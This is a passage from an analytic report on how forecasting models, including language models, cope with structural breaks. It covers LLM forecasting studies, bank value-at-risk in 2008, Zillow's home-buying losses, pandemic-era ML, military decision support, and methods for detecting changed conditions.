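| Predicting escalation every time | 132 | 528 | 0.33 |

The regression caught more escalations than GPT-4o and raised fewer false alarms. Llama caught 32 more escalations than the regression but raised 168 more false alarms. An aid agency that considers a missed escalation more than about five times as bad as a false alarm would have been better off with Llama. As with the parole board in the first section, which forecaster is more useful depends on how the user weighs the two kinds of mistake.

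Nemkova's conclusion also rests on a prompt in which only the date distinguishes a quiet month from a dangerous one. If the month falls after its training cutoff, a model given only a country's name and a date can do little more than state how violent the country usually is. A human expert cut off from the news would have to do the same. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases with heavy coverage and was correct in 115 (96%). The five escalations it missed, four of them in Iran, are too few to support much of a conclusion. Nemkova also did not separate the periods before and after the models' cutoffs, so some of the test months may fall before them.

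In a second experiment, Nemkova also gave the models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months, and both got worse overall. Llama's F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.25 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.17. The only improvement was in the countries with heavy coverage, where GPT-4o now caught three of the five escalations. Nemkova blames the way the models interpret the numbers, since the regression made good use of data from the same source.

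That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully support it. The models' figures stopped before the 30 days that the regression could see, and they counted events, although the question was about deaths. Nemkova accepts that richer evidence might have helped. The study does show that a very short prompt can produce an answer that never changes, which is useless for noticing a break. In Ethiopia, deaths rose past the threshold in 11 of 30 test periods, and GPT-4o, given only the name, predicted none of them.

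### Revising too little and revising too much

A forecaster who has the news can still misjudge it. They may stay too close to the old forecast, as the unrevised model of fuel prices did after the pipeline closed, or abandon a sound base rate because of a rumour.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, looked for the first error with a test they call EvolveCast. They used questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and revise their probabilities as news comes in. Six small open models forecast each question twice, once without news and once with a recent headline. For 1,613 question-headline pairs, the researchers compared the change in the model's probability with the change in the crowd's.

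The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed unchanged when the crowd's did, in only 21% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among "up", "down" and "no change" would match about a third of the time. When the researchers asked for one of those three answers instead of two probabilities, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases. This model was apparently better at interpreting headlines than at expressing their effect in numbers.

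Part of the sluggishness may come from the measurement. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, while the test counted any movement by the crowd. If the crowd moved from 60% to 62% and the model stayed at 6, the test recorded an error. A second version ignored changes of less than five points and gave equally poor results. However, it took its probabilities from how likely the model was to generate its own words, which is a poor guide to how likely an event is.

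The headline may not have caused the crowd's shift, either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that Yuan and colleagues retrieved their news by search and did not control whether it made the hypothesis more or less likely. It proposes a cleaner design that uses pairs of single sentences, one that should make a hypothesis more likely and one that should make it less likely, so that the right direction is known in advance.

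Among the small models, the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often when given every headline since the question opened instead of only the latest. Their match rates fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%, and they more often reported a change when the crowd had seen none. Showing a model the crowd's own forecast did not help.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found more dramatic overreactions in larger models. They asked four models 150 prediction-market questions that had opened between January and July 2025. The models answered each question with and without ten news excerpts from before it opened. The researchers removed some articles by hand because the search tool had returned pages from after the opening date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

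| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| All topics | 64 | 62 |

News helped on finance and sports and hurt on entertainment and technology, with almost no effect overall. Each topic had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's score on that topic by four points, and some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not get worse on any topic, and its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, while the other three declined. Newer models may handle news better, but a gain of five questions in 150 is weak evidence.

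The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model gave an 85% probability that they would not, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. Given headlines from April and May that suggested such a rise was likely, it gave a 65% probability that they would, but they did not. In another case, a model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Its search results were then mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, so it switched to that event and gave the wrong answer.

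Under Bayes' rule, evidence should move a forecast from 15% to 65% only if it is about ten times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't. Talk of higher tariffs is common in any trade dispute, including the many that end in a compromise, so the tariff headlines justified a far smaller revision. Gemini made the same mistake in the Iran study when it gave a 65% chance that Britain would join the war directly, citing opposition politicians who demanded it. Claude put the chance at 18%, because Britain had declined to take part in the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

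Both errors come from not assessing how strongly the evidence favours one outcome over the other. A general instruction to "pay more attention to the news" can't correct both, because it would help a model that relies too heavily on an outdated base rate but worsen the forecasts of one that gives too much weight to rumours. The errors also lead to different bad advice. After a real break, a model that updates too slowly may recommend a plan that suited the old regime. A model that updates too readily may report an opening to attack or make peace based on a few headlines, and recommend acting before the chance disappears.

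### Where models stand against expert forecasters

Most of the models in these studies are much weaker forecasters than the best current systems. In March 2026, Li and colleagues still cited a 2024 finding that models were well behind human experts. That finding is out of date, because by July the best systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, as the first section described.

It is less clear how well these systems handle surprises. They took longer to catch up on prediction-market questions, which more often concern novel events, but many of those questions also end with nothing unusual happening. In Karkar and Chopra's test, the models were most accurate on geopolitics, possibly because many geopolitical questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and it usually doesn't.

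A forecaster who misses every break can get a better average score than one who sees them coming. Suppose 99 of 100 questions end with no change and one ends in a war. The first forecaster gives every event a 1% chance. The second gives the war a 60% chance and every other event 12%. Their average Brier scores are 0.010 and 0.016, and lower is better, so the first forecaster ranks higher. But the second forecaster would have been far more useful to a government that had to prepare for the war.

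The dispute over record-breaking weather suggests scoring forecasters separately on the cases in which a break occurred, to find missed breaks, and on the cases in which they said one was likely, to find false alarms. Scoring only the cases in which a break occurred would give the top score to a forecaster who always predicts upheaval.

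## Deployed systems: what happened when conditions changed

Nobody had to act on the forecasts in those studies, but banks and businesses have committed billions of dollars based on models, sometimes just as the conditions the models had learned from were ending.

### Value-at-risk in 2007 and 2008

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often one in 100. Banks commonly estimate it by calculating what their present holdings would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past five years, then ranking the results. Five years contain about 1,250 trading days, so the 13th-worst loss is roughly the one-in-100 figure.

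Managers use VaR to limit how much traders may hold. Suppose a desk's VaR limit is $50 million. If the one-in-100 loss on its securities is 1% of their value, it can hold $5 billion of them. If calm markets bring that loss down to 0.5%, it can hold $10 billion. The limit lets positions grow after a quiet period, which may be just before a break, even though the model doesn't recommend buying anything.

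The Swiss bank UBS explained its failure in a 2008 report to shareholders on its write-downs. The bank held large amounts of securities backed by American home loans, many of them in a senior layer that would lose money only after the layers below it had been wiped out. Rating agencies gave this layer their top grade, and UBS used the grade to choose the price history for its value-at-risk (VaR) model. The prices of top-rated securities had barely moved in five years, so even unhedged holdings added little to the bank's VaR. Then house prices fell across the United States and borrowers defaulted at the same time. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on its American mortgage positions in 2007.

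UBS had chosen the wrong reference class. Its data covered top-rated securities in good years and included nothing like a nationwide fall in house prices. A VaR based on five years of data also reacts slowly, because twelve disastrous days can pass before the 13th-worst loss, which sets the VaR, comes from the new regime.

Goldman Sachs used VaR too, but its managers reacted earlier. Joe Nocera's "Risk Mismanagement" (*New York Times Magazine*, January 2009) describes how the firm's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row in December 2006. The losses were small, but if gains and losses are equally likely, the chance of ten straight losses is about one in 1,000. In Hendry's theory, such a run signals a break. The managers met, reviewed the positions and decided to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages. They could do so because other investors still wanted to buy. Those buyers would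 have disappeared if every bank had noticed at once.

In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told banks to calculate a second value-at-risk (VaR) figure using data from a year of severe market stress. This helps if a known crisis recurs, just as including strong storms in the training data helped the weather models, but it helps less in a crisis unlike any on record.

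### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. Its prices started from the Zestimate, a program that estimates what a home is worth today. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, the program uses past sales, tax assessments, public records and details such as size and location. The Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes.

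A company that resells homes also has to predict what they will be worth later. Zillow (2021) told investors on its November earnings call that it had needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead, and that its target was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Errors in valuing single homes mostly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but an error in forecasting the whole market does not. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offer, and owners are presumably more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a buyer whose estimates are right on average can still overpay for the homes it gets.

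#### A boom, then a slower boom

In the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted. Homes it had bought cheaply sold for more than planned, and in the second quarter it earned 5.76% on them, well above its target range. Zillow's chief operating officer attributed a good part of this to rising prices. The forecasts were already failing, but because they were too low, the errors made money. An alarm that treated underestimates and overestimates alike would have gone off at that point.

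Low offers also meant that Zillow bought fewer homes than it wanted, while rivals such as Opendoor grew faster. Investors sued over how its managers responded, and two court orders summarise their allegations without ruling on whether they are true. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the investors allege that managers began "Project Ketchup", which raised offers above the prices set by the algorithm and the firm's pricing analysts. They allege that the increase averaged between four and eight percentage points from about June to August. The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) gives an alleged maximum of 7% and adds the allegation that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

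Whatever the managers' motive, these additions worked like the intercept correction described in the theory section. If a home is worth $400,000 and the model expects a 3% rise before resale, but prices rise 8%, the forecast is $20,000 too low. Adding 5 percentage points to the predicted rise corrects the forecast while the boom lasts, but makes it $20,000 too high once growth returns to 3%.

House prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly, and Zillow had agreed to pay more for homes than it could now expect to get back. It had also bought far more homes than it could process. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow blamed the renovation backlog on a shortage of labour and supplies. The investors say that it had cut the work and pay it offered contractors, who then turned down jobs. Either way,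 homes stood unsold for longer, so each purchase depended on a forecast further into the future.

#### Who noticed, and what it cost

On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets used a simple price comparison to show that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid for them. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the company would stop buying homes for the rest of the year, and Zillow had confirmed a pause but attributed it to the backlog. According to Zillow's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), analysts had pointed out its trouble with forecasting seven times before, and the share price had not reacted.

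On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. This time its forecast was too pessimistic. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) put the fourth-quarter write-down at $93 million, because homes sold for more than the company had feared. Zillow also sold 8,353 homes instead of about 5,000. It still lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home sold that quarter, or about 6% of revenue.

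The company's home-buying and selling business lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Not all of that loss came from the slowdown, because the business had already lost about $118 million in the first half of the year, when prices were soaring, and the fourth quarter included some of the cost of closing it down.

#### The model's errors and the managers' choices

In Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the investors' lawyers blame the managers. They point out that Zillow admitted to a pricing error of up to 7%, which is about as much as managers had added to the algorithm's prices. If that is right, the algorithm's own prices might have been about correct by the autumn. But the same system's prices had been too low in the spring, so this could have been luck. Zillow replies that its pricing models improved, but not enough to make the business viable. On 5 October, the US Supreme Court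 refused to hear Zillow's appeal (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026), so the case continues, with a trial set for September 2027.

Some of the responsibility is clear without a verdict. Zillow said its forecasts missed in both directions by more than it had thought possible. But managers decided to expand, and nothing in the public record suggests that software recommended it. On the earnings call, Zillow's finance chief said the company had chosen to grow after a good first quarter, when its forecasts were not keeping up with prices. Zillow then bought three homes for every one it sold, which multiplied the cost of any error.

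Of these cases, this one comes closest to pressing an advantage, because Zillow bought faster while a rising market favoured it. But the company was also trying to catch up with competitors. In the wargames, GPT-5.2 took its greatest risks when it was losing, and Zillow's managers may have had a similar reason to hurry.

Zillow responded by ending the home purchases that depended on its forecasts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the company could have treated the pandemic as a freak event, adjusted the models and carried on, but that it would be naive not to expect more such shocks. The business also needed to be perhaps ten or twenty times larger to work, and at that size an error could have endangered the whole company. Zillow kept the Zestimate on its website, where a wrong estimate does not leave the company owning an overpriced house.

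### Models in the pandemic

A Bank of England survey from August 2020 covered 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

The survey did not ask which models had got worse, and banks could describe the effect only as small or large. It therefore gives no estimate of the money lost or of how many customers received a wrong decision. It also does not suggest that machine learning was especially fragile, since the banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too.

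Such a model can go wrong in lending. In an ordinary recession, people who lose their jobs often miss loan payments. In 2020 unemployment rose, but lenders let many borrowers postpone their mortgage payments. Suppose 10% of newly unemployed borrowers default in an ordinary recession, but only 4% do when they can postpone payments. A model that still uses 10% will recommend refusing loans that customers would have repaid. Such excessive caution is much harder to find afterwards than Zillow's error, which left the company with thousands of overpriced homes, because a loan that a bank wrongly refuses does not appear in its accounts.

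The survey took place in August 2020, when some banks may not yet have known that their credit models had failed. A bank learns that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower fails to repay, which can take years, and postponed payments delayed the evidence further. Other banks may have reported a problem that later turned out to be temporary.

A follow-up article, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), suggests that nobody could have forecast the downturn from economic data alone. It recommends checking models continuously instead of with one-off tests. Continuous checks will catch a sudden rise in fraud alerts within days, but lenders must still wait to learn whether loans are repaid.

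#### Systems that coped

Some banks made good use of machine learning during the same months to process the flood of requests for state-backed loans. The British government's "Bounce Back Loans" for small firms drew more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020. The government guaranteed these loans in full and did not require a check on whether the borrower was creditworthy. The software therefore did not have to judge creditworthiness, which could no longer be predicted from the old data, and only had to handle paperwork, which had changed much less.

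Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. *Fortune* magazine reported in June 2020 that panic buying had cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 61%, and that Instacart responded by giving it no more than about ten days of data instead of several weeks. A shorter record is noisier but contains less data from before the panic buying, which is the same trade-off as repeating the last fuel price after the pipeline closed.

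Instacart could do this because it learned immediately from each order whether a prediction had been right. Zillow had to wait months for a resale to find out. A military staff may see only a handful of comparable crises in a generation, so by the time it had enough recent cases to retrain a model, the conflict would probably be over.

### Why the known cases are mostly failures

Publicly known cases can overstate how often models fail when conditions change, because failures are more likely than successes to become public. Suppose 1,000 organisations rely on a model and it fails badly in 50 of them. If half of the failures become public but only 1% of the successes do, the public will hear of 25 failures and about ten successes. More than 70% of the known cases will be failures, although the true rate is 5%. Much of what outsiders know about Project Ketchup comes from a shareholder lawsuit,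 which would not have been brought if the model had worked. The Bank of England's survey is better evidence of how common such problems are, because it covered banks regardless of whether anything had gone wrong.

We also can't observe what would have happened without the model. Human valuers might have overpaid for homes in the summer of 2021 too, and a bank without VaR might have taken larger risks. Comparing firms that faced the same shock helps a little. UBS and Goldman Sachs both used VaR, so VaR alone doesn't explain why UBS suffered heavy losses while Goldman Sachs reduced its exposure early.

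When Zillow announced its exit in November 2021, the company appeared to have failed at something Opendoor could do. Then mortgage rates rose, and Opendoor reported a loss of about $1.4 billion for 2022, which made Zillow's exit look much better.

### What is publicly known about military systems

Military decision support covers two very different jobs. Target processing means finding people, vehicles or buildings in large amounts of data and proposing which to strike. Strategic advice is about whether to attack, press on, hold or negotiate. This report is mainly about strategic advice, but almost all the public evidence is about target processing.

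The best-known example of target processing comes from Gaza, where Israel used two systems called Lavender and Gospel. According to press reports cited by Probasco and colleagues, people checked the systems' output extensively before October 2023. After the Hamas attack, the policy changed, and one source said that "we put everything into automated systems". The shock changed how people used the software and led them to remove checks just when conditions had become least familiar. The reports do not say that it made the software's predictions worse. The Israeli military wanted more targets faster, as Zillow had wanted more homes. The reports do not describe the software in either case as recommending speed.

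Most of the evidence about strategic advice is advertising. Probasco and colleagues list several products, including one for which the contractor Leidos promises forecasts of instability up to five years ahead. A Johns Hopkins laboratory says that its project will let commanders "wargame" different strategies. Probasco and colleagues note that weather, which follows known physical laws and has far better data, is reliably predictable for only about a week. They also cite research that found few adequately validated combat models apart from those based on physics. They had no exact information about how the listed products work, so their list shows what sellers offer but is little evidence of what commanders have received.

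The 2026 war with Iran has not filled this gap. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had licences for Maven Smart System, but that does not show what the software recommended. So far, no public record shows whether any AI system advised for or against the attack of 28 February, predicted Iran's response, or favoured the April ceasefire. The war forecasts described in the previous section came from researchers' tests.

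#### Conditions for using such systems

Probasco and colleagues have no public record to learn from, so they work from the known weaknesses of machine learning. They advise a commander to ask what the system is meant to do, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand its output. A narrow tool, such as one that calculates what a sniper could see from a given point, is fairly easy to test, but an all-purpose chatbot that identifies enemy units, suggests plans and sends commands to drones is harder. Users will also tend to give the chatbot tasks that no one has tested it on.

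Their most relevant recommendation for a structural break is that commanders should be able to withdraw a system and should set the criteria for doing so in advance. Armed forces already treat rules of engagement this way, loosening or tightening them as a situation changes. They also recommend formal qualifications for operators, repeated certification of whole units, and a safety officer in each unit who follows developments in AI. Units should record incidents and publish some of them, which would gradually make the public record less one-sided.

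These are proposals from 2024, and Probasco and colleagues do not test whether they prevent bad decisions. Zillow's experience suggests that a criterion is hard to follow when results are better than expected. The company had publicly announced a clear one, which was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. When results first went outside that range, they were profitable, and the company bought more homes. A commander whose forces are advancing faster than the system predicted would be similarly tempted to press on. The criterion would have to apply to unexpectedly good results too, and someone would need the authority to enforce it while the campaign was going well.

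## Tests of detectors: can a system tell that conditions have changed?

A commander who has promised to withdraw a system when conditions change still has to notice the change. Software can help by measuring how much a new case differs from the training data, by detecting forecasts that repeatedly miss in the same direction, or by widening the range around a forecast whenever outcomes fall outside it.

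### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The best-known input score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how facts usually go together. Take a bank that records each applicant's income and requested loan, both in standard deviations from the average. Richer applicants usually ask for more, and the correlation is 0.8. An applicant two standard deviations above average on both counts is nothing special. One whose income is two below average and whose loan is two above is odd, although neither figure is more extreme than the first applicant's. The formula is

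D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of facts about the new case, μ is the average of past cases, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each fact varies and how the facts vary together. The first applicant comes out at a distance of 2.1 and the second at 6.3. If past applicants follow a normal distribution, 99% of them lie within about 3.0, so a bank that flags anything beyond that will flag only the second.

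Modern detectors apply the formula to features, the numbers that a neural network computes just before its final answer. As *MahaVar* (2026) describes, the developer averages the features of each class in the training data, such as cats and dogs, and estimates one covariance matrix for all classes. An input counts as familiar if its features are close to at least one class average. The method assumes that features are normally distributed around these averages. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) improves detection by first scaling all feature vectors to the same length, so that they fit this assumption better.

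Other scores use the network's output. A classifier gives each class a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities, the largest of which is its confidence. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Scores of 10 and 2 give a confidence of 99.97%, and so do scores of 5 and −3, although the lower pair may be a sign that the input resembles neither class. The energy score keeps that information:

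E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)),

where fᵢ(x) is the raw score for class i. It is about −10 for the first pair and −5 for the second, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example. A classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, a kind of picture it had not trained on. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

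Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such scores measure something other than novelty. A 50% forecast for a close election in a well-studied country is uncertain, even though the case is familiar. Likewise, a case can lie far from the average and still belong to the old regime. They find that larger models and more data do not solve the problem.

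For structural breaks, the more serious weakness is that inputs may look ordinary, like the loan forms in the first section. Even when inputs do become unusual, the change may come too late. In the cyclone experiment, a storm one day short of the pressure limit still resembled the training data, so an input score might have stayed low when a warning would have been most useful.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

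Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if the unfamiliar data may be anything, no method can always approach the best possible detector, however much familiar data it has.

The main obstacle is that the same evidence can appear whether or not conditions have changed. For example, armies gather troops near a border before both exercises and invasions. Suppose 30% of exercises and 60% of invasions produce the same satellite picture. An analyst who sees that picture will make fewer mistakes by calling it an exercise if invasions are less than a third of all cases, and by calling it an invasion if they are more. The analyst can't work out which rule is better from a record of past exercises, however long, because it contains no information about how common invasions will be.

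In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for the AUC, a popular measure of success that ignores how common new cases are. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random new one. Even if familiar and new inputs never overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a standard type, can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

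These theorems rule out a universal detector, but useful detectors are still possible. Fang and colleagues show that detection can succeed when new images clearly differ from the old ones in content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remark that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem. Under that standard, however, a user facing an unknown change would not know how much data is enough.

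Concept shift is the worst case for any of these scores, because old and new inputs can overlap completely. A detector then needs data on outcomes to identify the change.

### Watching the forecast errors

A standard way to do this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which factories have used for quality control since the 1950s. Let e be the latest forecast error, in multiples of the usual standard deviation. The monitor subtracts an allowance k for ordinary variation, adds the result to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it turns negative:

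S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + e(t) − k).

It raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen level. Here the allowance is 1 and the alarm level is 4.

| Week | Error | Error minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes in week 5, although no single error was shockingly large. A one-off error of 4.5 would raise the sum only to 3.5, and if later errors were near zero, it would return to zero within four weeks. CUSUM therefore responds to runs of errors, which are the better sign of a break according to Hendry's theory, and events like Professor Glotz's broken leg usually don't trigger it. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects forecasts that are too high instead of too low.

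The allowance sets the balance between fast detection and few false alarms. The next table gives approximate figures for one running sum with an alarm level of 4, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Allowance | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if errors shift by 2 | Average delay if errors shift by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 10,000 weeks | 5 weeks | 27 weeks |
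| 0.5 | 340 weeks | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |

Real forecast errors often cluster and include more extreme values than a normal distribution, so real monitors will tend to give more false alarms than this.

Even the faster setting needs about three outcomes to detect a large break, and outcomes can take months, as they did for Zillow. If a window of opportunity closes in two weeks, a monitor that needs three weekly errors will detect the change too late. Some forecasts never produce an error because nobody takes the action that would test them, such as launching an attack that was given an 80% chance of success or offering a ceasefire that a rival was expected to reject.

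An opponent can also keep the errors small, as the Chinese did during the lull before their attack of November 1950.

A partial remedy is to have the system make extra forecasts that can be checked quickly, such as tomorrow's shipping traffic or the wording of a rival's next statement. If these start to fail, the forecasts that take longer to check may be failing too. This works only if the break affects both kinds of forecast, which the developer has to judge in advance.

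### Intervals that widen after misses

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range. The developer collects, say, the model's last 100 errors and finds the size that 90 of them did not exceed. Adding and subtracting that amount from the forecast gives a range that should contain the next outcome about 90% of the time. The method works with any model, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, and a structural break violates that condition.

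Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a correction. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept, here 10%, and let α(t) be the share the method currently aims for. After each outcome it updates

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls the speed, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. A miss lowers α(t) from 10% to 9.55%, so the next interval is wider. A hit raises it by 0.05 percentage points. It therefore takes nine hits to cancel one miss, and the adjustments balance when exactly one outcome in ten is a miss.

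Gibbs and Candès prove that this method gives the target share of misses in the long run, with no assumption about how the world changes. When the method starts at α(1) = α = 10%, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With a step size γ of 0.005, this bound is 181/T. It is still 14.5 percentage points after 1,250 trading days, or about five years, and falls to one point after 18,100 days, more than 70 years of trading.

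That is the worst case, and the actual results were much better. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive intervals did well on all of them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, fixed intervals failed badly while the adaptive ones stayed near their target. But Gibbs and Candès measured the share of hits over two-year windows, and a two-year average can hide several weeks of very frequent misses at the start of a crisis.

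A larger step reacts faster but makes the intervals unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push α(t) below zero, and the method then gives an interval that includes every possible value. At 0.005 this takes 23 consecutive misses. Such an interval never misses, so it counts towards the guarantee even though it is useless to a decision-maker. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, using a method that adapts to the size of the shift. The earlier short-term results required the user to know that size.

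Wider intervals can improve a decision even though they don't correct the forecast itself. In the earlier fuel example, the old model would have kept forecasting a fall in price after the pipeline closed, but with a growing range around the forecast. If that range runs from 5 to 30 and the buyer's limit is 25, the buyer can see that the price could end up above or below the limit.

### Why most alarms are false

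Breaks are rare, so even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose a break occurs in one week out of 200, and a detector flags 90% of the weeks with a break and 5% of the others. Over 200 weeks, it would raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and about ten false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. People who receive so many false alarms may stop paying attention, a problem discussed in the next section.

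An alarm that is probably false can still matter, because it raises the chance of a break from 0.5% to 8%. Whether that changes the advice depends on the stakes. In the theory section's example, the commander should stop pressing the advantage once the chance of a new regime passes 12.5%, and the threshold for accepting the ceasefire is the same. One alarm is not enough to reach that threshold, but a second alarm from an independent detector of the same quality would raise the chance to about 62%, well above it.

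Fewer false alarms would help more than better detection. Catching every break instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%. If the detector still caught 90% of breaks but flagged just 0.45% of ordinary weeks, half of its alarms would be real. In practice, a stricter alarm threshold usually means missing more breaks or finding them later.

Adding detectors produces more false alarms unless each detector is made stricter. If 20 independent detectors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, at least one will go off in 64% of weeks when nothing has changed.

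An alarm from the same detector is much more likely to be right after an obvious shock. If a war has just begun and there is a 20% chance, based on past wars, that it has caused a structural break, an alarm raises that chance to 82%. An organisation could therefore use a high alarm threshold in quiet times and lower it after a visible shock, as long as it sets the rule beforehand.

### Forecasting models after a break

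A model may not need a separate detector if it adapts to a break on its own. Time-series foundation models are neural networks that train on huge collections of data series and can then forecast new series without further training. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, against classical statistical methods. They generated 7,200 artificial series, so none of the test data could have been in a model's training data.

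In one group of series, the level jumped by ten times the ordinary noise 70% of the way through the history that the models received. The models then had to forecast the next 12 values. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods, and its ranges were much better calibrated. Its 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% of the outcomes, depending on the length of the series. The classical methods treated the jump as ordinary variation and produced intervals about twice as wide, which contained 97% to nearly 100% of the outcomes. A buyer or commander using those intervals would have greatly overestimated the remaining uncertainty.

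This result is encouraging for cases where the break is already plain. The histories contained between about seven and 60 values from the new level. Ebrahim and colleagues chose this design to test adaptation rather than detection, and point out that no method can forecast a break that falls inside the forecast period. The model's training data may also have included similar jumps, since developers often use artificial series with level shifts. The study does not show how TimesFM-3 behaves after only one or two surprising values, which is when an adviser facing a closing window of opportunity would most need the model.

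Other recent models have trouble with much simpler patterns. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto series that a person could continue by eye. All three tended to pull their forecasts towards the historical average and underreacted to exponential growth. The old fuel-price model made a similar mistake after the pipeline closed, although in these tests the pattern had not changed.

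Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested leading indicators, signals that move before the outcome does and so could warn of a break before forecast errors appear. In the clearest test, a second series gave the exact future values of the first. On series that wander at random, this signal reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error from repeating the last value. A model that used the signal properly would have had almost no error.

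Two tests with real data compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a tiny 840-parameter model trained on the series in question. In one, the models forecast the flow of the Delaware River with or without readings from a second station about 14 hours' flow away. In the other, they received the future price of Nvidia's shares as an artificial "leading indicator".

| Test | Model | Error without the indicator | Error with it | Improvement |
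|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |
| Nvidia shares | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62% |
| Nvidia shares | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6% |

The two models were about equally accurate on the river, so the test is stronger evidence that Chronos-2 makes little use of the indicator than that it forecasts badly. DLinear also had an advantage because it had trained on the task. Extra training on leading indicators improved Chronos-2, but training on all the test patterns together improved it only slightly. In decision support, an analyst might supply an early sign of change, such as a rival's fuel purchases, and wrongly assume that the forecast has taken it into account.

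### Can a language model tell that it does not know?

An LLM could act as its own detector by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests this by mixing questions that have no proper answer with ordinary ones, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Some of the unanswerable questions omit a necessary fact or contain a false assumption, and others depend on events after the model's training cutoff.

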